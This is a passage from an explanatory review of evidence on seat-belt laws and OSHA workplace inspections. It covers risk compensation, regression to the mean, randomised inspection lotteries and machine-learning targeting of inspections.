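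Some estimates, however, link primary seat-belt laws to more non-occupant deaths. When Cohen and Einav used the logarithm of the death rate, primary laws were associated with an increase of about 8 per cent in these deaths, which they could not explain. They doubted that the cause was risk compensation, because they found no such effect for belt use itself. Anderson and colleagues found a similar rise for the same years, but it was no longer statistically significant with data up to 2019. When they gave larger states more weight, switches to primary enforcement were associated with roughly 9 to 14 per cent more non-occupant deaths in three of four versions of the analysis. They describe this as consistent with risk compensation.

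Non-occupant deaths are few and vary a lot from year to year, so the tests cannot detect a small effect, though they can rule out a large one. For primary laws in the full 1983–2019 data, the margin of error includes a rise of about 13 per cent. In Cohen and Einav's period, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 non-occupants died each year. If a law saved 7 per cent of the occupants, or 2,450 people, non-occupant deaths would have to rise by almost half to cancel the gain. Taken at face value, the unexplained 8 per cent rise would mean about 400 extra deaths. Cohen and Einav estimate that some 2,100 occupants were saved, so this would cancel about a fifth of the benefit. Secondary laws save fewer occupants, so even a modest rise in pedestrian deaths could cancel much of their benefit.

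The argument was more heated in Britain. Hansard (1985) records that in April 1985 Lynda Chalker, a transport minister, gave Parliament the raw counts for the law's first 20 months. Compared with the 20 months before the law, 11,110 fewer car drivers and passengers were killed or seriously injured. But cars killed or seriously injured 1,129 more pedestrians and 1,223 more cyclists, rises of 5 and 19 per cent. If the law caused all these extra casualties, they would offset about a fifth of the reduction among drivers and passengers.

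Raw counts make no allowance for trends that were already under way. Harvey and Durbin, who did allow for them, found a fall of half a per cent for pedestrians and a rise of 5 per cent for cyclists, neither of them significant. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* (Scott and Willis, 1985) found no convincing sign that belted drivers were hitting more people. The department's 1985 report had quoted increases of 4 to 7 per cent in pedestrian casualties, but Broughton traced these to the assumption of a straight-line trend, and they disappeared when the trend was allowed to curve. That left a slight rise in daytime pedestrian deaths and a slight fall in daytime deaths and serious injuries combined, and Broughton could not see how more reckless driving would produce both.

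John Adams of University College London, the law's best-known critic, was not persuaded. His *Seat belts* points to the number of pedestrians and cyclists killed for each car occupant killed, which rose from 0.81 in 1982 to 1.00 in 1983. But this ratio rises whether more pedestrians and cyclists die or fewer car occupants do, so it cannot show which happened. If belts cut occupant deaths by 19 per cent and other deaths stayed the same, the ratio would also go from 0.81 to 1.00 (0.81 ÷ 0.81).

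### Why a 42 per cent belt makes a 7 per cent law

Crash data put the cut in a belt wearer's risk of death at 40 to 60 per cent (42 in Evans's study), while the laws cut occupant deaths by a tenth at most. Most of that gap is arithmetic, since a law can save only people who start wearing a belt because of it:

cut in occupant deaths = effectiveness × added share wearing belts ÷ (1 − effectiveness × share already wearing them)

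This is the net-effect formula with no offset. It includes a division because belts were already preventing some deaths before the law, which lowered the starting total. For a primary law, with effectiveness of 0.42, the result is 0.42 × 0.22 ÷ (1 − 0.42 × 0.31), or 10.6 per cent.

| Law | Belt use | Predicted cut in occupant deaths | Measured cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| US secondary law | 31% to 42% | 5.3% | 1–4% |
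| US primary law | 31% to 53% | 10.6% | 5–9% |
| British law | about 40% to 95% | 28% | 19–25% |

The British starting figure is a rough average of the motorway and town rates. If belts were 60 per cent effective, the prediction for a primary law would be 16 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with any of the state studies. The evidence from the laws therefore favours the lower end of the crash-based range.

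If the prediction is based on the 42 per cent figure, the measured effect of primary laws is between about half and 85 per cent of what was predicted. Possible explanations for the 15 to 50 per cent shortfall are risk compensation and the kinds of people who ignored the law.

The second explanation could account for the whole gap in the United States. Suppose the 47 per cent of people who stay unbelted under a primary law are twice as likely as everyone else to have a potentially fatal crash. They would then make up so many of the deaths that the same 22-point rise in belt use would cut the total by only 6.9 per cent. For secondary laws, the predicted cut is 3.2 per cent. Both figures fall inside the measured ranges without any change in how people drive. The factor of two is an assumption, but it is plausible given Dee's finding about drinkers and young men and the fact that drunk drivers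 were involved in over 40 per cent of deaths in the early 1980s. The surveys may also widen the gap, because observers counted belts in daylight on midweek days, and many of the worst crashes happen at night.

Cohen and Einav also estimated how much deaths fall for each added belt wearer. By their figures, raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with 5,536 by NHTSA's method. Their linear estimate implies that, for people persuaded by laws, wearing a belt cuts risk by about a quarter of the average unbelted person's risk, as one would expect if those people were already safer than those who still don't wear belts. The estimate is also imprecise. When Anderson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a stricter margin of error, the range ran from almost no effect to nearly a half, which includes Evans's 42 per cent.

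Britain gives a better test of risk compensation because 95 per cent of people complied, so the reckless few who did not cannot explain much of a shortfall. People who had not worn belts before the law were probably the riskier drivers, which should have made the fall in deaths larger than 28 per cent. The measured falls were smaller, about 19 per cent for deaths by Broughton's adjusted figures and 23 per cent for drivers killed or seriously injured.

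That leaves roughly a fifth to a third of the predicted benefit missing. Part of the gap may be because Broughton's total includes rear-seat passengers, whom the law did not cover, and belts in British cars of the time may have been less effective than Evans's American figure. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain*, an engineering paper, concluded that deaths fell about as much as expected. Even if more dangerous driving explains the whole gap, it offset at most about a third of the predicted benefit for car occupants, and the pedestrian figures give little reason to think it offset that much.

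## Early plant and industry studies of OSHA

OSHA began operating in April 1971 under the 1970 workplace act, which applied across the country from the start. Researchers therefore could not compare states that adopted the law in different years, as they could with seat-belt laws. To find out whether OSHA prevented injuries, they compared industries or plants that had received different amounts of enforcement. Studies in the 1970s mostly found no effect. Later studies, with more data, found modest reductions in injuries at plants that inspectors had fined.

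### Why inspections are hard to evaluate

Comparing a plant's injuries before and after an inspection avoids the selection bias caused by OSHA targeting dangerous workplaces. But it introduces another bias, regression to the mean, because an unusually high injury count tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a plant that averages 10 injuries a year has 16 in an unlucky year and is inspected as a result. The next year it will probably have about 10 again even if the inspection has no effect, and a before-and-after comparison will make it look as if the inspection cut injuries by 38 per cent.

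Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied workplaces whose injury rates had put them on OSHA's main inspection list. Over four years, the rate of serious cases at these workplaces fell from 19.1 to 9.5 per 100 full-time workers, though inspectors had made planned visits to only 30 per cent of them. If each visit prevented 1.8 cases per 100 workers, as the study estimates, the visits would explain only about half a case of that 9.6-case fall. Most of the rest was regression to the mean, along with a general decline in injuries.

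A 1981 study of factories in Maine, by William Cooke and Frederick Gautschi, probably has this flaw. It found that OSHA citations cut the days lost to injury by 23 per cent in plants with more than 200 workers, and by 37 per cent in those with more than 300. But the plants that OSHA visited started with far more lost days than the others, and the economist John Ruser later showed that unexplained high injury rates fall without any inspection.

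Employers also report their own injuries, and may report fewer when a low figure keeps inspectors away. From 1981 to 1988, OSHA inspectors began by checking a plant's injury log and left if the plant's rate was below the manufacturing average. Ruser and Robert Smith estimated in 1988 that plants subject to these checks under-reported injuries by 5 to 14 per cent.

Under-reporting can bias a study in either direction. If uninspected plants hide injuries to avoid a visit, inspected plants look worse by comparison and inspections seem useless, but if inspected plants hide injuries to avoid a second visit, inspections seem to work. Ruser and Smith (1991), in *Reestimating Osha's Effects*, found some under-reporting among uninspected plants but none among inspected ones, so in the 1980s the bias probably made an effect harder to find.

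### The first studies

*The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (Viscusi, 1979) compared industries from 1972 to 1975 and found no significant effect of OSHA on injuries or companies' spending on safety. Viscusi argued that the fines were too low to give employers a reason to comply. By one calculation for 1975, the average fine was $26 per violation and the average firm had a 2 per cent chance of being inspected in a year, so the expected fine for leaving a violation in place was 52 cents a year.

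Smith (1979), in *The Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates*, tried to avoid the targeting problem by comparing plants inspected early and late in the same year. OSHA had chosen both groups for similar reasons, but the early group had more time to benefit. Smith found that inspections cut injury rates by about 16 per cent in 1973 but had no significant effect in 1974. David McCaffrey used the same approach for 1976 to 1978 and found no effect.

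This method can easily miss a real effect. Suppose an inspection immediately cuts injuries by 10 per cent. A plant inspected at the start of March then has 8.3 per cent fewer injuries over the year, and one inspected at the start of November has 1.7 per cent fewer, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. If new guards and training take six months to work, the gap shrinks to 3.3 points. Plants inspected early in the year also tended to have higher injury rates to begin with, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

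Bartel and Thomas (1982), in *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries*, examined whether inspections did little for safety because employers ignored the standards or because the standards prevented few injuries. They estimated three linked equations, for how OSHA allocates inspections, how far industries comply, and how many injuries follow. Enforcement improved compliance, and compliance reduced injuries, but only slightly. Raising the inspection rate by 10 per cent cut the lost-workday rate by 0.4 per cent, so doubling inspections would cut it by less than 3 per cent. In the version published in 1985, the effect on injuries was still small and depended on how the equations were set up.

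Bartel and Thomas also disputed the idea that OSHA was too weak to be noticed. The average chance of inspection was low, but that average covered millions of small shops and offices that needed little supervision. In their sample of manufacturing industries, there were about 30 inspections a year for every 100 establishments in the mid-1970s, and inspectors visited General Motors 614 times between 1972 and 1975. On this view, the main weakness was that OSHA's standards mostly covered equipment, while many accidents came from how people, machines and the workplace interacted, so in the net-effect formula the rules addressed only a small share of the harm.

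By the end of the 1970s most economists who had looked at the question thought OSHA had achieved little. Opponents of the agency still relied on this conclusion in the 1990s, when the Cato Institute's *Abolishing OSHA* said there was no indication of any significant reduction in injuries. But the early studies could not rule out an effect of 2 or 3 per cent, which was too small for them to detect.

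### Penalties and longer records

Viscusi returned to the question in 1986 in *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation, 1973-1983*. This time he found that inspections reduced lost-workday injuries by 1.5 to 3.6 per cent. The result did not hold for the other measures of injury, and he called the evidence "quite mixed". He found no sign that OSHA had become more effective, and thought the results differed from the first study's because he had more years of data.

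Wayne Gray and John Scholz had a more detailed source, the injury records of 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985, which they matched to OSHA's inspection files. In outline, their equation was:

change in log injuries = year effect + b₀ × (inspection this year) + b₁ × (last year) + b₂ × (two years ago) + b₃ × (three years ago) + effects of industry and of changes in staff and hours

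Using the change in injuries rather than the level removes lasting differences between dangerous and safe plants. The four inspection terms let the benefit build up over time, and their sum is the total effect. In *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, Gray and Scholz report that injuries fell by 22 per cent over the few years after an inspection that imposed a penalty. Inspections without a penalty had no detectable effect.

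The 22 per cent applies only to the plants OSHA penalised, about 9 per cent of the sample in an average year. Across all the plants, enforcement reduced injuries by about 2 per cent (0.093 × 22). This explains much of the apparent conflict with the early research. A study of whole industries averages the penalised plants with the rest, and a 2 per cent change is hard to detect when injury rates also rise and fall with booms and recessions.

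The finding does not prove that the fines themselves improved safety. Nearly every inspection that ended in a penalty had also found a serious violation, so the data cannot separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the inspector finding a hazard. Plants with nothing to fix would not be expected to improve.

The same two researchers claimed a much larger effect from deterrence. *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (1990) estimated that 10 per cent more enforcement would cut injuries by about 1 per cent in large, frequently inspected firms. According to Leeth's review in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, their estimates imply that all of OSHA's enforcement together cuts injuries by 10 to 16 per cent. More than 90 per cent of that cut would come from plants that took care because they feared an inspection.

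Gradual cuts are hard to see in a falling trend, which weakens Smith's objection that a 16 per cent cut would be obvious in the national figures. His better objection is that inspections were so rare and fines so small that the threat of them should not have achieved ten times as much as the inspections themselves. The estimate also extrapolates from the effect of small differences in enforcement to no enforcement at all, which is far outside the data.

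Ruser and Smith (1991) also used the newer data, repeating the early-versus-late comparison for 1979 to 1985, but found no reduction in injuries from inspections or the threat of them. Leeth trusts Gray and Scholz more because they looked at inspections that uncovered hazards and followed the plants for several years, whereas Ruser and Smith could follow them for only eight to eleven months. Leeth concludes that enforcement cut workplace injuries by 2 to 4 per cent in the 1980s.

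### The effect shrinks

*The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2002) applied the same method to three periods. The table gives the fall in injuries after an inspection with a penalty. The right-hand column uses a method that allows for OSHA choosing to inspect plants whose injuries were getting worse.

| Period | Basic estimate | Allowing for how OSHA chose plants |
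|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 15% | 22% |
| 1987–91 | 8% | 15% |
| 1992–98 | 1%, not distinguishable from zero | about 7%, preliminary |

The last figure on the right comes from only 860 plants, nearly all of them large. The decline also appears in the version that Gray and Mendeloff published in 2005, which gave basic estimates of 19.2, 11.6 and 1 per cent.

Gray and Mendeloff checked whether OSHA had shifted towards kinds of plants or inspections where the effect on injuries was smaller. But the effect of inspections had declined in nearly every group, and Gray and Mendeloff could not explain why. One possible reason is that other plants were improving too. Manufacturing injury rates fell by about a quarter in the 1990s, and some researchers credit employers' efforts to contain the rising cost of compensation insurance. If uninspected plants were fixing the same hazards for that reason, an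 inspection would make less difference.

The decline may also reflect a flaw in the earliest estimate. In the early 1980s, inspectors on planned visits checked a plant's injury log first, then inspected and fined mainly plants with high recent injury rates. Those plants were also the most likely to improve without an inspection. Gray and Scholz tested for this, so it is unlikely to explain their whole result.

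Results for smaller plants were more encouraging but harder to interpret. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) studied manufacturing plants with fewer than 250 workers from 1992 to 1998. They separated injuries that OSHA standards are meant to prevent, such as getting a hand caught in a machine, from those the standards barely address, such as straining a back. After inspections that led to a penalty, injuries the standards are meant to prevent fell by 7.2 per cent, and the others fell by 11.2 per cent. Citations for missing machine guards did not reduce caught-in injuries, but they seemed to reduce falls from a height.

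The authors' explanation is that a citation makes managers pay more attention to safety in general. That is plausible, but regression to the mean, or another cause unrelated to the inspection, could also have reduced injuries at these plants that the standards don't cover.

A later study of Pennsylvania firms with 20 to 250 workers, covering 1998 to 2005, seemed to show that the effect had recovered. Injuries fell by 19.3 per cent over the two years after a penalty inspection. But when the same researchers used a four-year window, as Gray and Mendeloff had, the fall was only 3.9 per cent.

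### Just above and just below the cutoff

In 1999 OSHA changed how it chose workplaces for planned inspections, which created a natural experiment. It had been targeting dangerous industries, but inspectors kept finding safe plants in them. Under the new plan, Site-Specific Targeting, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 establishments a year and put those with injury rates above a cutoff on its primary inspection list. The rate was the number of cases per 100 full-time workers in which a worker missed days, moved to another job or had duties restricted.

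For factories, the cutoff for 2002 injuries was 15. A factory that reported 15.1 was probably much like one that reported 14.9, but its chance of a planned inspection was far higher. Li and Singleton compared injury rates on the two sides in the first calendar year after the inspections, using this calculation:

effect of an inspection = jump in the injury rate at the cutoff ÷ jump in the share inspected

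The study has to divide the drop in serious cases at the cutoff by the rise in the chance of inspection, because OSHA did not visit every workplace on the list and did visit some below the cutoff. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points. In the 2017 draft of the study, an inspection prevented about 1.8 serious cases per 100 workers, or about a fifth of the rate near the cutoff. That corresponds to a drop of only about 0.4 cases per 100 workers at the cutoff.

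Regression to the mean affects workplaces on both sides of the cutoff about equally, so it does not bias this comparison. Employers also do not seem to have underreported injuries to stay below the cutoff. They filed their reports before OSHA set it, and Li and Singleton found no cluster of workplaces just under it. They also found no jump in injuries at the cutoff in states that did not take part in the plan.

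The estimate is still fragile. The effect found four years after the original report had disappeared by years five and six, though the estimates for those years were imprecise. The rate of all recorded cases, including those that needed only medical treatment, fell by less than half as much, and that fall could be due to chance. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections may have made injuries less severe, but the same pattern would appear if employers kept injured people on their usual duties and recorded only medical treatment.

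The estimated effect was 1.05 fewer cases in manufacturing, 0.12 fewer in other industries and 0.63 more in health services, none of them statistically significant. An overall estimate should fall within the range of the estimates for its parts, but 1.8 does not, probably because the method chooses a different band of workplaces around the cutoff for each analysis. This is a reason to treat the figure of a fifth as rough. A consultancy that evaluated the plan for OSHA using only 2007 data found a small effect that could be chance, and so did Li and Singleton when they used only that year.

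Even a reliable result at the cutoff would apply only to workplaces near it, which had higher injury rates than about 85 per cent of those surveyed. At the lower cutoff for OSHA's secondary list, the chance of inspection rose by less than 4 percentage points, and injuries did not change measurably.

### What the reviews conclude

Systematic reviews gather every study that meets set criteria and grade the evidence. The 2013 Cochrane review of safety enforcement concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, though the size of the reduction is uncertain and the evidence is of low quality. In 2016, Tompa and colleagues reported strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, while inspections without penalties appeared to have no effect.

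Li and Singleton's study, which came after both reviews, found the opposite pattern over time, with a gain in the first year and none detected later. The timing of any benefit is therefore unsettled. A newer Campbell Collaboration survey, by Bondebjerg and colleagues (2023), maps which kinds of workplace regulation researchers have studied but does not combine their results into a new estimate.

### Inspections and the existence of OSHA

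All the inspection studies compare workplaces that were equally subject to OSHA, so they cannot measure the effect of having OSHA at all. Measuring that would require similar workplaces without such a programme, and the 1970 act left very few. States may run their own programmes, but these must be at least as effective as the federal one.

National injury figures from before and after the act are not comparable either. To get around this, John Mendeloff estimated how hiring, the share of young men in the workforce and other factors had affected manufacturing injuries before OSHA, then used those estimates to predict how injuries would change from 1970 to 1975. The actual changes did not differ significantly from his prediction. Richard Butler later looked for a faster fall in workplace deaths after 1970, allowing for other causes, and found none.

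Mendeloff's most informative evidence came from state compensation records, which did not have this problem. Injuries from getting caught in or between equipment, which many early standards addressed, were 19 per cent lower in 1974 and 27 per cent lower in 1975 than they would have been without OSHA. They made up only about a tenth of all injuries, so Mendeloff put the overall reduction at about 2 per cent. That was too small to show in the totals, because strains were rising as states made compensation more generous.

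We also largely don't know how much employers comply without an inspection. In Li and Singleton's data, about three-quarters of planned inspections led to at least one citation, but OSHA had chosen many of those workplaces for their bad records, so they don't represent workplaces nationally. Inspections do improve compliance at the workplaces inspected. *Longitudinal Patterns of Compliance with OSHA Health and Safety Regulations* (1991) estimates that they reduced the expected number of citations at an inspected manufacturing plant by 3.0 between 1972 and 1983.

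Inspectors reach few workplaces. Federal and state programmes made about 75,000 inspections in 2016, roughly one for every 107 of the country's eight million workplaces and a fifth fewer than in 2011. OSHA counted about 1,850 inspectors in the early 2020s, or one for every 70,000 workers. Fines are also small compared with employers' other costs. Leeth estimates that private employers paid $50 billion to $100 billion in extra wages for dangerous work in 2010, while OSHA's initial penalties came to less than $150 million.

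These figures make a large deterrent effect unlikely, but some employers may follow a standard because it is the law, or because their insurer or union insists on it. Injury counts also miss much of what OSHA does about disease, since illnesses from dust or chemicals can take years to appear. Gray and Jones found that violations of exposure limits at manufacturing plants fell with repeated health inspections, and that the first had the strongest effect. They argued that research on safety rules alone may underestimate OSHA's contribution.

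## Workplaces inspected by lottery

Researchers comparing plants had to separate the effect of an OSHA inspection from OSHA's reasons for making it. A lottery removes this problem. If factories are chosen from a list at random, the chosen and unchosen ones should be equally dangerous on average, and regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. California's regulator and OSHA each used such lotteries for years, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson later studied both.

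### California

From 1996 to 2006 California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were not picked. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. With the margins of error (converted from the paper's logarithms), the reduction could be from 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and from 8 to 40 per cent for cost. The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

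Cal/OSHA chose the inspected workplaces by lottery, but the researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves because they had no record of which other workplaces were in the draw. They matched each inspected workplace with a firm in the same industry and region that had a single site, at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. If several firms qualified, they took the one closest in number of employees.

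Matching can only account for what the databases record. The controls could include any firms that Cal/OSHA left out of the draw for unrecorded reasons, and any that it drew but inspectors, who had some discretion, did not visit. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress, called the study a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. CLEAR, the Labor Department's clearinghouse for research, classed it as non-experimental, with "moderate" evidence. CLEAR is right about the design, although the two groups did have similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

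The study had better data than most earlier work because it counted workers' compensation claims rather than entries in employers' injury logs. Inspectors often find that logs are incomplete and order employers to improve them, which can make an inspection seem to cause injuries. According to Levine, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

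The evidence on jobs is stronger than the evidence on sales. The estimated effect on employment was a rise of 2.7 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 5.8 per cent, so large job losses are unlikely. For sales, the margin ran from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so a meaningful loss is possible. By 2006, about 4 per cent of the inspected firms and 6 per cent of the controls had closed, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

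Levine estimated that each random inspection saved roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, and that all state and federal inspections together might save as much as $22 billion a year. The second figure is much too high, because the firms in the study were about three times as dangerous as the average Californian firm, and the study did not cover the roughly half of inspections that follow complaints or accidents. Both figures are also based on the assumption that every cost of injury falls by 26 per cent. Using the 9.4 per cent fall in injuries instead would cut the $230,000 to about $83,000.

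### The federal lottery

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting plan, the source of the cutoffs that Li and Singleton studied, also used a lottery. Each year its primary list held roughly 3,500 workplaces and its secondary list the next 7,000 or so. Many local OSHA offices could not visit every workplace on their primary list, so they entered the number they could manage and OSHA's software picked that many at random. An office that finished its primary list did the same with the secondary one. Because OSHA kept the lists, researchers could identify the workplaces that were not picked, which they could not do in California.

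The researchers chose their method before they looked at which workplaces OSHA had chosen. They assigned imaginary inspections at random 500 times, looked for the equation that most reliably found that these had no effect, and posted their plan publicly in July 2015.

Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that supported the study, reports the results of the planned analysis of 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries, meaning those that kept someone off work, by 3 per cent. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.07), and researchers usually want fewer than 5. Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces, so the effect on those they inspected was about 4 per cent (3 ÷ 0.8). Arnold Ventures describes the evidence as "highly suggestive but not yet strong".

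Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reported a much larger effect from the same lottery.

| | Planned analysis | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 13,251 workplaces | 16,141 entries on the lists, counting a workplace again each time it appeared |
| Period | Year of the draw and the next three | Year of the draw and the next four |
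| Fall in serious injuries if chosen | 3% (p = 0.07) | 3.5% (p about 0.04) |
| Allows for controls inspected later | No | Yes |
| Fall per inspection | 4% | 9% |
| Serious injuries avoided per inspection | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The effect of being chosen is nearly the same in both columns. Between the first plan and the final paper, the researchers lengthened the follow-up period, improved the matching of inspection records to workplaces, and allowed for special features of the 2002 and 2003 lists. These changes moved the p-value across the usual threshold, but that means little because the 3.5 per cent estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. Even if the true effect were 3.5 per cent, a second lottery of the same size would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time.

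Most of the jump from 4 to 9 per cent comes from what happened to the losers. A workplace that lost one draw could appear on a later list and win. Johnson and colleagues give the share that OSHA had inspected under the plan by the end of each year:

| Years after the draw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 18% | 73% | 76% | 78% | 78% |
| Not chosen | 0% | 6% | 17% | 24% | 28% |
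| Gap, in percentage points | 18 | 67 | 59 | 54 | 50 |

The gap in inspection rates averages 50 percentage points over the five years. If that gap led to a 3.5 per cent difference in injuries, inspecting every chosen workplace and none of the others would have led to a difference of about 7 per cent. Dividing by 0.8, as the planned analysis did, assumes that OSHA never visited the workplaces that weren't chosen, so the resulting 4 per cent is too low. The paper's estimate of 9 per cent is a little above this rough 7, but the margin of error around the 7 runs from almost zero to about 14, so the two are compatible.

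The number of injuries avoided rises even more, from 0.8 to 2.4, partly because the later figure also counts an extra year. Even the lower figure suggests the inspections were worth their cost to OSHA. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, and the researchers put the social cost of a serious injury at $53,529, so avoiding 0.8 serious injuries is worth about $43,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on fixing hazards.

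The federal study had to rely on employers' own reports, so an inspection could have changed record-keeping as well as safety. When the researchers left out every workplace that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping, the effect of being chosen for inspection rose from 3.5 to 4 per cent. This suggests that better record-keeping hid a little of the benefit, but it does not rule out deliberate under-reporting. About 15 per cent of the sample filed no injury reports in the follow-up years, but this was equally common among workplaces that were chosen and those that were not.

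The researchers also compared workplaces just above and just below the cutoffs for the lists, much as Li and Singleton had. They found a fall of about 22 per cent per inspection, but this estimate covers only the following year and workplaces near a cutoff. The lottery's estimate of 9 per cent is a better guide to the effect of the average inspection under the plan.

### The Labor Department's own trial

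The Labor Department also commissioned a trial designed as an experiment from the start. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, report on 2,520 workplaces. OSHA was to send some a letter warning that their injury rates were high, others a letter and an inspector, and the rest neither.

The evaluators planned to measure injuries with OSHA's annual survey, but OSHA cancelled it in 2012, so they had to use injury logs that inspectors collected on follow-up visits. OSHA mistakenly left 215 of the 425 control workplaces in the inspection part of the trial off the list for those visits. Of the 425 controls, 71 per cent had no usable injury rate, compared with 47 per cent of the workplaces chosen for inspection. The evaluators gave more weight to workplaces that resembled the missing ones, but this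 cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

The injury rate was 7.4 per cent lower at the workplaces chosen for a letter and an inspection, with a margin of error from 25 per cent lower to 10 per cent higher. With data from fewer than 600 workplaces, the trial could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 21 per cent. The smallest detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a 3.5 per cent effect would have taken about 21,000 workplaces. The U.S. Department of Labor warns in its summary that the lack of a significant result does not mean enforcement had no benefit.

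The test of the letters also failed, because OSHA accidentally included most of the control workplaces when it published the names of letter recipients online. Being listed can prompt calls from safety consultants and equipment sellers. The only remaining difference between the groups was the letter itself, and the estimated effect was under 1 per cent.

### Choosing where to send inspectors

A lottery with thousands of workplaces can also show where inspections do the most good. Johnson and colleagues trained software on half of the lottery sample to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection and how many an inspection would prevent. They tested the predictions on the other half and repeated the process with 250 different splits.

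In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted the largest reductions. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. By their estimate, up to 16,000 fewer workers would have been injured over the decade they studied. This is a large gain for one programme but a small one for the whole country, where private employers had about 1.2 million such injuries in 2005 alone.

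One reason for the gain is that OSHA used injury rates from two years earlier, and some workplaces with high rates had only had one bad year. Another is probably that injury rates don't reflect a workplace's size. Suppose an inspection cuts serious injuries by 9 per cent everywhere. It prevents about 0.45 injuries a year at a warehouse with 60 workers and 5 serious injuries a year. It prevents 3.6 at a factory with 1,000 workers and 40 serious injuries, although the factory's injury rate is less than half the warehouse's.

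Inspecting more large sites has drawbacks that are not included in a count of injuries. An inspection under the plan could take from three hours to four weeks, depending partly on the size of the site, so the same number of visits could take many more hours. Inspectors would also visit fewer small, very dangerous sites. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge concerns about fairness, and about software whose choices are hard to explain. Their predictions of injuries held up well against actual injuries, even for workplaces outside the lottery. But nobody can check the predicted benefit of an inspection in the same way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without the inspection.

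OSHA's updated plan still targets inspections mainly at workplaces with high or rising injury rates, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect*.

### Effects on other workplaces

An inspection may also affect safety at workplaces the inspector never visits. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) uses the federal lottery to compare the other sites of firms whose workplaces were chosen with the other sites of firms whose workplaces were not. Over the next four years, an inspection reduced the serious injury rate at a firm's other sites by 2.2 per cent on average, and by 7.7 per cent at those in the same region.

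Firms have a reason to fix the same hazard at all their sites, because OSHA can cite a "repeat" violation if another of their sites broke the same rule in the previous three years. Gains at the other sites can matter as much as those at the inspected one. If a firm has four other sites, each with as many injuries as the inspected one, a 2.2 per cent fall at each of them prevents about as many injuries as a 9 per cent fall at the inspected site.

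The researchers found no clear effect on other firms nearby, even in the same industry, perhaps because those firms didn't know that an inspection had taken place. Publicity seems to reach them. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with large penalties. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used a cutoff rather than a lottery, comparing cases just above and just below the penalty size that triggered a press release. It found that other workplaces broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries after a press release. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. That estimate is for compliance, and earlier research found that better compliance reduced injuries only slightly, so a press release probably prevents fewer injuries than 210 inspections would.

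### What lotteries cannot measure

Deaths are too rare for any of these studies to detect an effect on them. If the roughly 7,000 chosen entries in the federal sample had 150 workers each, about 173 workers would die on the job in five years, at a rate of 3.3 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. A 3.5 per cent cut would save six of them, but chance alone would typically make the totals for two groups this size differ by about 19. Explosions and other disasters that kill many people at once are rarer still. The studies also give little reason to assume that deaths fall in proportion to injuries, since road accidents and assaults cause many deaths at work.

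Like the other inspection studies, a lottery also cannot measure deterrence that affects inspected and uninspected workplaces alike. Johnson and colleagues looked for deterrence among workplaces that OSHA had not chosen for inspection. Those just above a cutoff, which had faced a higher chance of a visit, had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below it. But OSHA did not tell employers they were on a list, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so employers could hardly have reacted to the difference in risk of inspection. The result is evidence that small changes in OSHA's targeting rules do not affect uninspected workplaces, but it does not show how employers would behave if OSHA stopped inspecting altogether.

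A lottery of inspections also cannot measure the effect of the standards, because they apply equally to workplaces that are not inspected. Levine argues that the California results still provide some indirect evidence about the standards, since enforcing useless rules would have raised costs without reducing injuries. That is reasonable for rules that employers follow only after an inspection, although some of the reduction could have come from inspectors giving advice and drawing managers' attention to safety. The argument does not cover rules that employers follow without being inspected. If every factory had put guards on its presses as soon as OSHA required them, a lottery of inspections would find no benefit from the rule, even if it had prevented thousands of amputations.

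## Aviation records and accident investigations

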